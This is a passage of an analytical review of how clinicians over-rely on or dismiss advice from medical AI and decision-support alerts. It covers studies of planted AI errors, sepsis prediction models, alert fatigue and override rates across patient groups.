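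In 2023 Dratsch and colleagues planted the errors on purpose. They asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks, and showed them ratings that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. Sánchez gives the share of mammograms that the radiologists rated correctly:

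| Radiologists' experience | Suggestion correct | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Very experienced radiologists resisted the wrong advice better than the others but still got more than half of these cases wrong. However, the experiment used no real AI, no patient depended on the answer, and the supposed product failed far more often than systems in clinical use do. Sánchez reads the experiment as evidence that radiologists are susceptible to wrong advice, but doesn't treat its figures as an estimate of what happens in routine screening.

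Later studies found the same susceptibility, with more variation. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers examined brain scans, some of which an AI had falsely marked as showing an aneurysm. Inexperienced readers called the falsely marked scans unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without the AI, but in only 7 of 30 with it. Very experienced readers called them unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings both with and without the AI.

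Software can also mislead readers by failing to flag a cancer. Sánchez describes an eye-tracking study in which ten breast-screening readers in Britain's National Health Service interpreted 60 examinations. On cancers that the AI missed, their median sensitivity was 71% without the AI and 39% with it. These professionals, doing their own job, made the same kind of omission errors that Skitka had produced in undergraduates. However, the sample was small and the researchers had deliberately included many AI errors.

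### When the AI is rarely wrong

A trial with a real and much more accurate model gives a very different impression. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested PulmoFoundation, which reads microscope slides of lung tissue. Eight pathologists each diagnosed 658 cases twice, four weeks apart, once with the model's prediction and once without, giving 5,264 pairs of readings. Half of the pathologists used the model first.

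Accuracy was 83.2% without the AI and 91.7% with it, and all eight pathologists improved. A pathologist got the case right without the AI and wrong with it in only 32 pairs (0.6%). In 12 of those (0.2%) the pathologist had adopted a wrong prediction, and in the other 20 the prediction was right.

Yet the pathologists did not resist wrong predictions especially well. The published counts allow the same calculation as for CORA, the system that Chanda and colleagues tested on dermatology questions. In 34 pairs, the pathologist was right unaided and the AI was wrong, and the pathologist stayed right in 22 of them. This gives a relative self-reliance (RSR) of 65%, the same as for the CORA physicians. Relative AI reliance (RAIR) was 59%, compared with 64% for CORA. The sample of 34 pairs is small, and because the readings were weeks apart, some changes may be ordinary inconsistency on difficult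 slides.

The harm was rare mainly because pathologists had few chances to be misled by the model. The share of decisions that wrong advice spoils is the product of how often the AI is wrong, how often the clinician would have been right in those cases, and how often the clinician then gives up the right answer. The table compares the trial's pathologists with Dratsch's very experienced radiologists. It assumes that the radiologists, unaided, would have been right on the 12 cases with planted wrong suggestions as often as they were when the suggestion was correct, which probably exaggerates the harm.

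| | PulmoFoundation | Dratsch, very experienced |
|---|---|---|
| AI wrong | 2.3% of readings | 30% of readings |
| Clinician right unaided, when AI wrong | 28% | 82% (assumed) |
| Right answer given up | 35% | 45% |
| Decisions spoiled | 0.2% | 11% |

The last row differs by a factor of almost 50, but the third row hardly differs. Most of the contrast comes from the AI's error rate, and much of the rest from which cases it got wrong. A real model tends to fail on hard cases, where the clinician is often wrong as well. PulmoFoundation made no errors on the third of cases that the pathologists found easiest. A researcher can plant an error in an easy case, where the clinician would probably have been right without the advice.

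The benefit also depends on the choice of cases. Accuracy rose by 19.6 percentage points on the hardest third of cases but did not improve on the easiest, where unaided pathologists were already right 99% of the time.

Counting every match with wrong AI advice as automation bias can overstate the bias, because the clinician may have been wrong without the advice. In one pathology experiment, the AI was wrong in 120 readings, and the pathologist's final diagnosis matched the wrong prediction in 93 of them (77.5%). In 81 of those 93, the pathologist had also been wrong without the AI. Some studies don't correct for this. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation with radiology residents, counts every answer that matches the AI's wrong suggestion as automation bias.

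In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026) measured how often a doctor's diagnosis matches an AI's error by coincidence. Thirteen family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. The AI produced suggestions every time, but the doctors saw them in about half of the consultations. When the AI was wrong, the doctor's first diagnosis matched its error in 29 of 51 consultations with the suggestions visible and in 19 of 47 with them hidden. The adjusted rates were 56% and 39%, so most of the matches with visible suggestions might have occurred anyway. The difference was not statistically significant. One author is affiliated with the company that makes the tool.

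PulmoFoundation's rate of harm was low, but it may be higher at other hospitals. On a related task, distinguishing primary lung tumours from metastases in surgical specimens, the model's AUC was 0.989 on cases from the developers' own hospital and 0.869 at another. (AUC measures how well a model separates two groups, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance.) If the model makes more errors at a new hospital, and pathologists there still abandon a third of their correct answers when it is wrong, it will cause more harm.

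In the trial itself, relying too little on the model led to far more errors than relying on it too much. Pathologists who were wrong unaided stayed wrong in 324 readings despite a correct prediction from the model, while they adopted an error from the model in 12. The model alone was right 97.7% of the time, six percentage points more often than the pathologists who used it.

### What raises or lowers over-reliance

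In a 2012 systematic review, Goddard and colleagues listed experience, trust, workload, task complexity and time pressure among the factors that may affect automation bias. The evidence is much better for some than for others.

Experience usually protects clinicians from wrong advice, as it did in Dratsch's study and the aneurysm study. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes an experiment in which physicians' accuracy held steady when an AI gave bad advice with a convincing rationale, while medical students deferred more. Less experienced clinicians also have more to gain when the advice is right. With PulmoFoundation, junior pathologists improved by 12.5 points and senior ones by 4.4. The pattern has exceptions, such as the expert readers in Povyakalo's data. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*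 (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 45 studies and found that experienced clinicians may benefit less from AI support, though not consistently.

Expert clinicians can also err the other way, by dismissing correct advice. In *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, dermatologists were hard to mislead because they rarely took the AI's advice. They kept 86% of their correct answers when the AI was wrong, but adopted its correct answer in only 10% of the cases where they were wrong themselves.

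Lyell and Coiera's 2017 review examined how automation bias relates to the difficulty of verifying a system's output. People defer more when verification is harder. A radiologist can inspect a marked spot in seconds, whereas checking a proposed diagnosis may require almost the same reasoning as making one. Sánchez suggests that this difference could explain why AI improves detection in mammography and colonoscopy more reliably than it improves open-ended diagnosis, but nobody has tested the explanation directly. In Gaube and colleagues' first experiment, inaccurate advice was especially harmful on X-rays with abnormalities behind the heart or at the top of the lung, where readers often miss them.

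Jackson and colleagues found that AI explanations can raise trust in wrong recommendations as well as right ones, much as citations did for the CORA physicians.

There is little direct evidence from clinicians on the effects of time pressure and workload. Parasuraman and Manzey linked complacency to competing tasks, which are common on a busy ward. According to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*, Rohan Khera and co-authors conjectured that time pressure would probably compound such errors, in an editorial on an experiment with imaging models made wrong for particular patients. Qazi and colleagues also suspected that time pressure and fatigue contribute, but they gave both of their groups the same 75 minutes. It would be easy to run a trial that gave physicians the same wrong advice but allowed some five minutes per case and others fifteen.

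### From the vignette to the ward

Physicians may check advice less carefully in a vignette study than they would for a real patient, because no one is harmed if they are careless. But they also have about twelve minutes for each case, work without interruptions, and may suspect that a study of AI includes deliberately wrong advice, all of which could make them check more carefully than usual.

The error rate is the clearest difference. Half of the vignettes in Qazi's flawed set contained a planted error, and the 14-point loss depends on that proportion. If losses scale with the number of errors, the average loss would be about half a point with one flawed vignette in 50. The 28-point loss on the flawed vignettes is more useful for prediction, though it may also change. Clinicians who work with a tool for months might learn where it fails, or stop checking its advice because it is rarely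 wrong.

Vignettes also omit most of what clinicians do with advice. Sivaraman, Morrison and colleagues (2025) argue in *Over-Relying on Reliance* that measures such as trust and reliance often fail to capture when decision support is useful to clinicians. A doctor on a ward can order another test, ask a colleague or re-examine the patient an hour later. These steps can catch an error that would be counted as final in a vignette study, provided that the doctor is still unsure enough after seeing the advice to take them.

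Physical simulations fall between the two. In the intensive-care simulation, physicians examined a mannequin, reviewed its data and then told an experimenter playing the bedside nurse how much fluid and blood-pressure medication to give. *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* describes a similar simulation with 38 intensive-care physicians. Such studies can include competing tasks and a second person who might object, without exposing patients to the planted errors.

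Researchers cannot ethically plant dangerous errors in real care, so field studies have to look for indirect signs. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a real-world trial of PreA, a chatbot whose output supported medical consultations. The researchers tried to tell from doctors' notes which doctors had used PreA's output, and did little better than chance, so the doctors were apparently not copying it wholesale. But the test could not detect a doctor who followed one wrong suggestion and wrote it up in her own words.

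## Ignoring alerts and advice that are right

Dismissal means discounting an alert or advice that the clinician should have acted on. Rajkomar and colleagues use "dismissal bias" more narrowly, for alerts that are systematically wrong for one patient group. But clinicians ignore good advice about patients of every kind. Hospitals usually look for this in their records of overrides, which are decisions not to follow an alert, whether right or wrong.

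A clinician may fail to act on an alert or recommendation for at least four reasons, and each needs different evidence:

| | What happens | What would show it |
|---|---|---|
| Justified override | The advice is wrong, or doesn't suit this patient, and the clinician rejects it | Independent reviewers of the chart agree with her |
| Alert fatigue | Alerts are so numerous, repetitive or often false that staff respond to them less | Responses to correct alerts fall as the load rises |
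| Algorithm aversion | The clinician sees the system make a mistake and loses more confidence in it than she would in a colleague | People abandon a system after its errors, even though it still beats the alternative |
| Advice read but not taken up | The clinician reads good advice and leaves it out of her plan | The final plan lacks items that were on her screen |

A doctor worn down by alerts may dismiss a false one, making the right decision for a bad reason. Distinguishing fatigue from considered disagreement still matters, because sending fewer alerts might reduce fatigue but would not change the decision of a doctor who read a recommendation carefully and preferred her own plan.

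### What an override rate leaves out

Suppose two teams each receive 1,000 alerts, of which 100 are correct. Team A examines every alert and follows the 100 correct ones, while Team B follows 100 chosen at random.

| | Team A | Team B |
|---|---|---|
| Override rate | 90% | 90% |
| Correct alerts overridden | 0 | 90 |
| Share of overrides that were justified | 100% | 90% |
| Share of correct alerts dismissed | 0% | 90% |

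Both teams have the same override rate. Reviewing the overrides is of limited help, since 90% of Team B's were justified simply because most of the alerts were false. The teams differ in the share of correct alerts they dismissed, which a hospital can calculate only if it knows which alerts were correct.

*Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies of alerts that appear when a doctor prescribes a drug. Doctors overrode between 46% and 96% of the alerts, and the studies' reviewers judged between 29% and 100% of those overrides appropriate. In one study of outpatients, doctors overrode alerts about interactions between drugs less often than drug-allergy alerts (60% compared with 77%), but reviewers judged far fewer of the interaction overrides appropriate (12% compared with 92%).

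Clinicians often have good reason to override allergy alerts. The patient may have taken the drug before without a reaction, or the recorded allergy may be a mistake. Clinicians also commonly gave "will monitor" as a reason, which justifies an override only if somebody then monitors the patient.

Each study used its own criteria for whether an override was appropriate, so results are hard to compare between studies, even though reviewers within a study usually agreed closely with one another. In two of the studies, both in intensive care, doctors overrode about 92% and 87% of interaction alerts. Reviewers judged 82% of the overrides appropriate in the first study and none in the second, but the doctors probably didn't differ that much. Some of the inappropriate overrides probably did matter, however. Five of the 23 studies looked at harm from drugs, and Poly and colleagues list an increase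 after inappropriate overrides in all five.

### How fatigue arises

In *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, Ancker and colleagues (2017) used the records of 112 primary-care clinicians to test two explanations of alert fatigue: overload, in which clinicians have too much to sort through at once, and desensitisation, in which they gradually stop responding to an alert they have seen many times. The results favoured overload. Each additional reminder in a visit lowered the likelihood that the clinician would accept a reminder by 30%, and acceptance also fell as the proportion of repeated reminders for the same patient rose. If desensitisation were the cause, responses to newly introduced reminders should have declined over time, but they did not.

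The third cause is a low positive predictive value (PPV), the share of alerts that are correct. Ignoring such alerts may be reasonable. If missing a case does ten times as much harm as an unnecessary check, checking is worthwhile only when the patient has more than a 1 in 11 chance of having the condition, or about 9%. Staff who learn that 4% of a system's alerts are correct would then do less harm overall by ignoring them, unless they have another reason for concern. If missing a case does a hundred times as much harm as an unnecessary check, they should respond even at 4%. Before blaming staff for alert fatigue, a hospital should therefore work out whether responding to its alerts does less harm than ignoring them.

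Override records sometimes show that doctors still distinguish between alerts. Yoo, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Alert Override Patterns With a Medication Clinical Decision Support System*, analysed 102,887 alerts in a Korean emergency department, where they appeared as a line of text beside the order and did not interrupt the doctor. Doctors overrode 64% of them. The rate was 57% for the most severely ill patients and 69% for the least ill, and residents overrode more than senior faculty did (64% against 56%). Doctors who had stopped reading the alerts would be unlikely to override fewer of them for sicker patients. The study did not judge which overrides were appropriate, so we can't tell whether the senior doctors were more careful or just more compliant.

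### A popular diagnosis that few people measure

Alert fatigue is a common explanation for high override rates, but researchers seldom establish that it is present. Ray, Wilson and colleagues, in *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support* (2026), searched 22 systematic reviews for a definition that could be used to decide whether staff are fatigued. They found one, which used the number of alerts as a proxy. Ten of the reviews reported override rates, but only three reported whether the overrides were appropriate.

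Ray and colleagues use the outpatient study above to show why this matters. Doctors overrode between 24% and 85% of alerts, depending on the type, whereas general fatigue should have led them to override every type at about the same rate. They may instead have underestimated how dangerous drug interactions are, or the alerts may have explained the danger badly. Showing fewer interaction alerts would fix neither problem and might remove some that patients need.

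They propose to measure fatigue as a sustained fall in appropriate responses from an established baseline, after accounting for other influences such as seasonal workload. Nobody has validated this measure yet, and it can miss fatigue that began before an alert was introduced. A nurse who already gets too many alerts from other systems may ignore a new one from its first day, so her response rate never falls. The measure would also have detected no fatigue with the new reminders in Ancker's study, because responses to them did not decline, even though clinicians accepted fewer reminders when several arrived together.

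### Two sepsis systems

Sepsis alerts are a good place to study dismissal, because early antibiotics save lives and the early signs resemble many other illnesses. The Epic Sepsis Model, from a large US supplier of electronic health records, was in use at hundreds of hospitals before outsiders had properly tested it. Andrew Wong, Erkin Otles and colleagues did so at the University of Michigan in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021). The Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS) ran at five Johns Hopkins hospitals from 2018 to 2020, and Henry, Adams and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Adoption, Impact, and Factors Driving Adoption for TREWS*, studied how clinicians used it. The published counts give the following comparison:

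| | Epic model, Michigan | TREWS, five hospitals |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital stays or visits | 38,455 | 469,419 |
| With sepsis | 7% | 2% |
| Flagged | 18% | 7% |
| Sensitivity | 33% | 82% |
| Share flagged among patients without sepsis | 17% | 5% |
| PPV | 12% | 25% |

The Epic model had an AUC of 0.63, where 0.5 is no better than chance. It flagged 6,971 patients, of whom 843 had sepsis, and clinicians had already started timely antibiotics for most of those 843. The other 183 had not received antibiotics in time, so the model flagged about 38 patients for each one whose care the alert might have changed.

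Epic had reported much better figures. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* attributes the difference partly to how each side defined sepsis and its onset. Epic relied on billing codes, which the Michigan team considered too imprecise to be useful to clinicians. The Michigan study found a large number of mostly false alerts, which are a likely cause of alert fatigue. It did not measure how staff responded, though it concluded that the model creates "a large burden of alert fatigue".

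Henry and colleagues did measure responses. Doctors or other senior clinicians recorded a judgement on 89% of all TREWS alerts, and they did so within three hours for 73% of all alerts. Earlier studies of decision support typically reported responses to between 6% and 45% of alerts. However, a response is not the same as agreement. Clinicians confirmed sepsis in 38% of the alerts they evaluated and dismissed the rest. Here is roughly how those judgements compare with a later classification of the records:

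| | Later classed as sepsis | Not classed as sepsis |
|---|---|---|
| Clinician confirmed the alert | 5,388 | 5,256 |
| Clinician dismissed the alert | about 2,200 | about 15,400 |

Most of the dismissals were right, but clinicians also dismissed many correct alerts. Henry and colleagues examined a more strictly defined group of 2,463 patients, who had not yet been prescribed antibiotics when the alert appeared and later received them for at least four days (or until they died or left for other care). Clinicians had dismissed 712 of these alerts (29%). They were more likely to do so when the patient lacked key symptoms of sepsis, was younger or was very ill in other ways, and during evening and night shifts. An early warning could add most when a patient lacks typical symptoms, but clinicians also find it least convincing then.

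Some clinicians may also have accepted false alarms too readily. Almost half of the confirmed alerts in the table were for patients whom the later classification did not count as septic, although that classification is imperfect. Henry and colleagues say they had no measure of whether the system led to unnecessary antibiotics.

### Accuracy or workflow?

TREWS was more accurate than the Epic model, but perhaps by less than it first appears. Henry and colleagues compare a rate of one in three for TREWS with a PPV of 2.4% for Epic's model. The TREWS figure counts alerts that clinicians confirmed, whereas the Epic figure counts only sepsis that began within a day of an alert. Counting patients the same way for both models gives a PPV of 25% for TREWS and 12% for Epic's. Sepsis was less common in the TREWS study, which makes a high PPV harder to reach, but the two studies also defined sepsis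 differently.

The workflow at Johns Hopkins was unusual too. TREWS alerted clinicians with an icon on their patient list, not a pop-up or pager message. Clicking the icon opened a screen that showed the factors behind the alert and the state of the patient's treatment, and asked whether the patient had sepsis, though clinicians could ignore the question. Teams that included local clinicians taught staff about the system before it went live, and weekly emails reported how each unit was using it.

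No hospital randomised staff to one system or the other, so we can't tell how much accuracy and workflow each contributed to the difference between them. Although TREWS alerts didn't interrupt anyone, clinicians were less likely to respond in time on units that had received many alerts in the previous 24 hours. Emergency department staff were 22% more likely than others to respond in time, perhaps because they saw most of the alerts and spent more time in the electronic record.

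When clinicians confirmed a sepsis alert within three hours, the patient's first antibiotic order came a median of 1.85 hours sooner than when they dismissed the alert or left it unanswered. Henry and colleagues adjusted for severity and symptoms, but a doctor who already suspects sepsis will confirm the alert and order antibiotics quickly, so the alert may not have saved all of that time. Henry, fellow researcher Suchi Saria and Johns Hopkins all had a financial interest in Bayesian Health, the company that licensed the technology.

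### How the two systems have changed

Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022, which hospitals can tune to their own patients. Andrew Wong also led its largest outside test, *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026), which followed 227,091 encounters at four US health systems. Version 2 beat version 1 on every measure at every site, with an AUC between 0.82 and 0.92. With the threshold set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, its PPV ranged from 13% to 26%, compared with 7% to 14% for version 1. As of August 2025, 95 healthcare organisations used version 2, but more than 100 still used version 1.

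Those PPVs count each patient once, but staff see each alert separately. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) ran an untuned copy of version 2 silently at three Massachusetts hospitals and calculated the PPV both ways. Per patient, it was 14.5%, or six false alerts for each true one. When they checked hour by hour whether sepsis followed within eight hours of the score, it was about 4%, or 24 false alerts for each true one. Wong and colleagues found a similar burden with tuned models, which produced 21 to 35 alerts for each case of sepsis that began within 12 hours.

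Muting repeat alerts, as CHARTwatch does for 48 hours in Toronto, reduces the number clinicians receive but can make the alerts less accurate. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated an eight-hour mute, the model's hour-by-hour AUC fell from 0.62 to 0.53, barely above chance. They think this happened because early false alerts muted later, better-timed ones for the same patients.

The FDA cleared Bayesian Health's current sepsis software in April 2026. In a test on 7,732 hospital encounters, the software flagged 185 of the 233 patients with sepsis (79.4%) (FDA, 2026). This missed the target set in advance, which required the lower end of the confidence interval to exceed 80%, but the FDA cleared the software on its overall performance. Of 1,895 flags, 11.7% were correct. Counting each encounter once raises the PPV to about 19%, which is within the range for Epic's second version, though Bayesian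 Health's software caught more of the sepsis cases. The comparison is rough because the populations and definitions of sepsis differ. Neither test measured how often clinicians dismissed correct alerts, so it is unclear whether the 89% response rate at Johns Hopkins would hold elsewhere.

### Losing faith after a visible mistake

Unlike alert fatigue, which builds up over many alerts, aversion to a model can follow a few memorable errors. In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey asked people to make forecasts, such as how well business students would do, and to choose whether to tie their pay to a statistical model's forecasts or a human's. People who had seen the model's forecasts, including its mistakes, were less willing to choose it, even if they had seen it outperform the human.

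A clinician who abandons a strong system after seeing it fail once will do worse. If the system is right in 95% of cases and she is right in 75%, she should expect it to fail about once in every 20 cases, while she would be wrong in about five of every 20 on her own.

It is less clear how common this aversion is among clinicians. Most TREWS alerts were false, so frequent users had many chances to develop it. Yet clinicians who had recently evaluated an alert were 22% more likely to respond to the next one in time, and less likely to dismiss it when the patient did have sepsis. This is weak evidence against widespread aversion, because clinicians who disliked the system may have stopped responding and so no longer counted as recent users. In Gaube's X-ray experiment, radiologists rated advice as poorer when they thought it came from an AI but relied on it just as much, so a low opinion of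 a system need not lead clinicians to dismiss its advice.

### Good advice from a language model, left out of the plan

A doctor who asks a language model a question has chosen to read the answer, so alert fatigue is a less likely reason for ignoring it. She may still leave out much of what it recommends. Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues tested this in *First, do NOHARM* (2025, revised 2026), using 100 cases based on questions that primary-care doctors had sent to specialists at Stanford. For each case, at least three physicians, most of them specialists, rated a long list of possible actions from harmful to essential.

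In April 2026, 101 US generalist physicians each wrote management plans for six of the cases, giving 606 plans. Each physician handled two cases with conventional resources and no AI, two with access to OpenAI's GPT-5.4, and two with any resources they chose, in varying order. An automated grader compared the plans with the specialists' ratings. Plans lost marks for including harmful actions and for leaving out appropriate ones, and errors that could cause severe harm counted most.

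Physicians scored higher when they had access to AI, but still lower than the leading models alone, partly because some physicians never used the AI. Those who did use GPT-5.4 sent it an average of only 1.8 messages per case. Wu and colleagues compared 222 of these conversations with the plans that followed and found that physicians had left out many appropriate recommendations from GPT-5.4. The physicians also had good ideas that GPT-5.4 had not raised. If they had added all its recommendations to their own plans, the combined plans would have scored higher than both their actual plans and GPT-5.4's.

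A simplified example shows how that can happen. The F1 score is twice the number of appropriate actions in the plan, divided by the sum of that doubled number, the number of inappropriate actions included and the number of appropriate actions missed. Suppose a case calls for ten equally important actions. The physician lists five of them. The AI lists eight, including four of the physician's five, and adds two inappropriate actions.

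| Plan | Appropriate | Inappropriate | Missed | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physician alone | 5 | 0 | 5 | 0.67 |
| AI alone | 8 | 2 | 2 | 0.80 |
| Everything from both | 9 | 2 | 1 | 0.86 |
| Everything from both, without the inappropriate actions | 9 | 0 | 1 | 0.95 |

Accepting all of the AI's advice doesn't always improve the plan. If the AI had listed eight inappropriate actions, the combined plan would score 0.67, no better than the physician alone. So the result in the real study depended on GPT-5.4 giving little harmful advice. The last row shows what a careful human reviewer is supposed to add, and the physicians in the study fell well short of it.

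### Unresolved warnings in Kenya

At Penda Health's clinics in Kenya, the AI Consult tool comments on clinicians' notes without being asked. In a survey reported in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support*, the first study of the tool, all the clinicians who had it thought it improved their care, and 75% called the effect substantial. Even so, Penda had to actively encourage them to use it.

The later randomised trial by Agweyu and colleagues enrolled 9,691 patients under the care of 103 clinical officers (clinicians who are not doctors but diagnose and prescribe). The clinicians entirely ignored nearly a quarter of the red alerts that experts reviewed. Like other override rates, this figure doesn't show how many of the ignored alerts were correct, and only ignoring a correct alert counts as dismissal.

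Ignored warnings may be one reason why better decisions in the trial did not significantly reduce treatment failures, but the trial was also too small to detect a modest reduction. Treatment fails for about 2% of these patients, or roughly 97 in a group of 4,850. If the tool prevented one failure in ten, the number would drop to about 87, a difference that chance could easily produce. Epocrates reports that detecting modest gains in such a setting would take more than 100,000 patients. Antibiotic-related costs were lower with the tool, according to ReachMD, so the advice seems to have changed some prescriptions.

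### Did the physicians have good reasons?

Physicians may leave out advice for reasons that a scoring rubric cannot capture. A recommended test may be appropriate in general but too expensive or too far away for a particular patient. In the NOHARM study, specialists rated only medical harm to the patient and were told to disregard cost. They also worked mainly in academic hospitals, where doctors may order more tests than a generalist elsewhere would think sensible.

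The grading may also have exaggerated the omissions. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the automated grader was strict and often marked an action as missing when the plan only implied it. Many of the actions marked missing concerned counselling and follow-up. An experienced doctor would tell patients to come back if they get worse, but might not write that down.

Other features of the study count against this defence. The instructions asked for a complete plan. The cases were entirely in writing, so no physician could have noticed something at the bedside that the specialists didn't know. The rubric did not simply reward longer plans, because inappropriate actions lowered the score and leaving out an action of uncertain value did not count as an omission. Adding back all the advice the physicians had left out raised their scores, whereas it should have lowered them if the physicians had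 mostly been filtering out bad advice.

The objection therefore probably explains some of the missing items, particularly routine counselling, but not the whole gap. It is stronger in a real clinic. A clinical officer at Penda may ignore a warning about a missing test because the family can't pay for it, or because she has examined the child and the notes leave out what she found. Chart reviewers could easily count either decision as dismissal unless she recorded her reason.

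## Whether alerts are ignored more often for some patient groups

If alerts about one group of patients are wrong more often, clinicians may learn to ignore them, which is dismissal bias in Rajkomar and colleagues' sense. Four things have to be true for this to harm patients, and each needs its own evidence:

| Step | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| Alerts about the group have a lower positive predictive value (PPV) | The PPV in each group, checked against a diagnosis that does not itself reflect unequal care |
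| Clinicians notice | Their estimates of how often alerts are right in each group, or a change in behaviour after false alerts about that group |
| They respond less to alerts about that group | Response rates to the same alert, by the same clinicians, for similar patients |
| Correct alerts about the group go unanswered | Response rates to the correct alerts alone, and ideally what happened to the patients |

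If clinicians respond less to a group's alerts without having noticed any difference in accuracy, the cause could be prejudice, or the group may receive different alerts, and making the model more accurate would not remove either cause.

### How a gap in accuracy could grow

Suppose a model has 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity in two groups of 1,000 patients. In group A, 10% of patients deteriorate, and in group B, 5% do. The last column shows what happens if the hospital lowers the threshold for group B, which raises sensitivity there to 90% and reduces specificity to 80%. The response rates are assumptions, and each applies equally to correct and false alerts.

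| | Group A | Group B | Group B, lower threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients who deteriorate | 100 | 50 | 50 |
| Correct alerts | 80 | 40 | 45 |
| False alerts | 90 | 95 | 190 |
| PPV | 47% | 30% | 19% |
| Share of alerts staff act on (assumed) | 80% | 60% | 45% |
| Deteriorating patients who get a response | 64 (64%) | 24 (48%) | 20 (about 40%) |

The model is initially equally sensitive in both groups, but group B's deteriorating patients are less likely to get a response. Lowering the alert threshold for group B catches five more of these patients, but about four fewer get a response because staff now ignore more than half of the group's alerts. The change helps group B only if staff act on more than 53% of its alerts. For its deteriorating patients to get a response as often as group A's (64%), staff would have to act on 71% of group B's alerts, even though four in five are false.

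All of this depends on staff treating the two groups' alerts differently. If they notice only that about 39% of all alerts are correct, and act on 70% of alerts in both groups, then 56% of the deteriorating patients in each group get a response. Group A then loses some care because of group B's false alarms, which is ordinary alert fatigue.

A single clinician might not notice the difference between the groups. If she saw 20 alerts about each, on average about nine would be correct for group A and six for group B. About one time in six, she would by chance see at least as many correct alerts about group B as about group A. To notice the difference, she would also have to find out how each case ended, which staff on short shifts often don't.

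### Are alerts less often right for some groups?

In their test of Epic's second sepsis model at four US health systems, Wong and colleagues recorded sepsis 1.6 to 2.2 times as often in White patients' encounters as in Black patients'. Their fairness audit compared the model's scores and AUC between groups, but not its PPV. We can estimate the PPV by assuming that each site's overall sensitivity and specificity apply equally to both groups:

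| | Recorded sepsis, Black patients | Recorded sepsis, White patients | Estimated PPV, Black patients | Estimated PPV, White patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 2.8% | 4.5% | 9% | 14% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 3.0% | 6.8% | 14% | 27% |
| Emory Healthcare | 3.0% | 4.9% | 24% | 34% |
| MetroHealth | 1.3% | 2.3% | 16% | 26% |

The true gaps may be smaller. If White patients at these hospitals are older or sicker on arrival, the model will probably give them higher scores, even those without sepsis. That would add false alerts for White patients and bring the two PPVs closer together.

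Label bias could also make the PPV for Black patients look too low. Wong and colleagues counted a case as sepsis only if clinicians had ordered a culture and given at least two doses of antibiotics. If doctors overlook infections more often in Black patients, some of those patients' sepsis goes unrecorded, and correct alerts about it count as false. A clinician who judged the alerts by the same record would learn to distrust them because of these mislabeled cases.

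The gaps between hospitals are as large as those between groups. The model's overall PPV was 13% at Michigan and 26% in Oregon. Staff whose alerts are more often false may respond less to all of them, so a group could have its alerts ignored more often because its patients mostly attend hospitals where the model does badly. The data from these four sites do not show that pattern for Black patients, who account for 66% of encounters at Emory, where the PPV was 25%, and only 15% at Michigan.

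Evidence on other models is harder to interpret. Byrd and colleagues (2023), in *Validation of a Proprietary Deterioration Index Model and Performance in Hospitalized Adults*, tested a commercial early-warning score on 13,737 patients at eight hospitals in the American Midwest. Their measures of bias were 14% worse for American Indian or Alaska Native patients and 19% worse for patients who chose not to disclose their ethnicity, but a worse result on these measures need not mean a lower PPV. CHARTwatch, the Toronto system, had similar sensitivity across groups but lower specificity in the oldest patients, according to *Equity signals from a deployed early warning model*. Its alerts could still be correct more often for the oldest patients than for others if the oldest patients deteriorate more often.

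### Override rates by race and sex

The largest comparison comes from the University of Alabama at Birmingham Hospital, where researchers examined 5,120,114 alerts. Clinicians overrode 82.27% of alerts about Black patients and 81.30% of those about White patients, a difference of about ten overrides per 1,000 alerts. For some individual alerts the difference was statistically significant, as even small differences can be with so much data, but it was generally small. Clinicians also gave broadly similar reasons for their overrides.

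Clinicians varied a great deal, however, and the average could hide that. If half of them had an override rate five percentage points higher for Black patients than for White patients, and the other half had one five points lower, the hospital's overall rates for the two groups would match. The researchers concluded that racist behaviour, if present, was not widely systemic, and that the differences between clinicians needed closer study.

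*Evaluation of Provider Clinical Decision Support System Adoption Rates by Patient Race* (Viswanadham, Jones and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2,849,606 alerts shown to 512 primary-care clinicians in New York. The clinicians acted on 14.65% of the alerts. Before the researchers adjusted for which alert was shown, clinicians were about 2% less likely in relative terms (roughly a quarter of a percentage point) to act on an alert about a Black patient than about a White one, and more likely to act on alerts about Asian and Hispanic patients. When the researchers compared responses to the same alert, no difference by race or ethnicity was statistically significant.

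Black and White patients had different mixes of alerts. Relative to preventive-care reminders, alerts about social circumstances were about 2.5 times as likely for Black patients as for White patients, and alerts about medication were less than half as likely. Clinicians acted less often on the alerts about social circumstances. A group can therefore benefit less from decision support even when clinicians respond to each alert in the same way for all patients.

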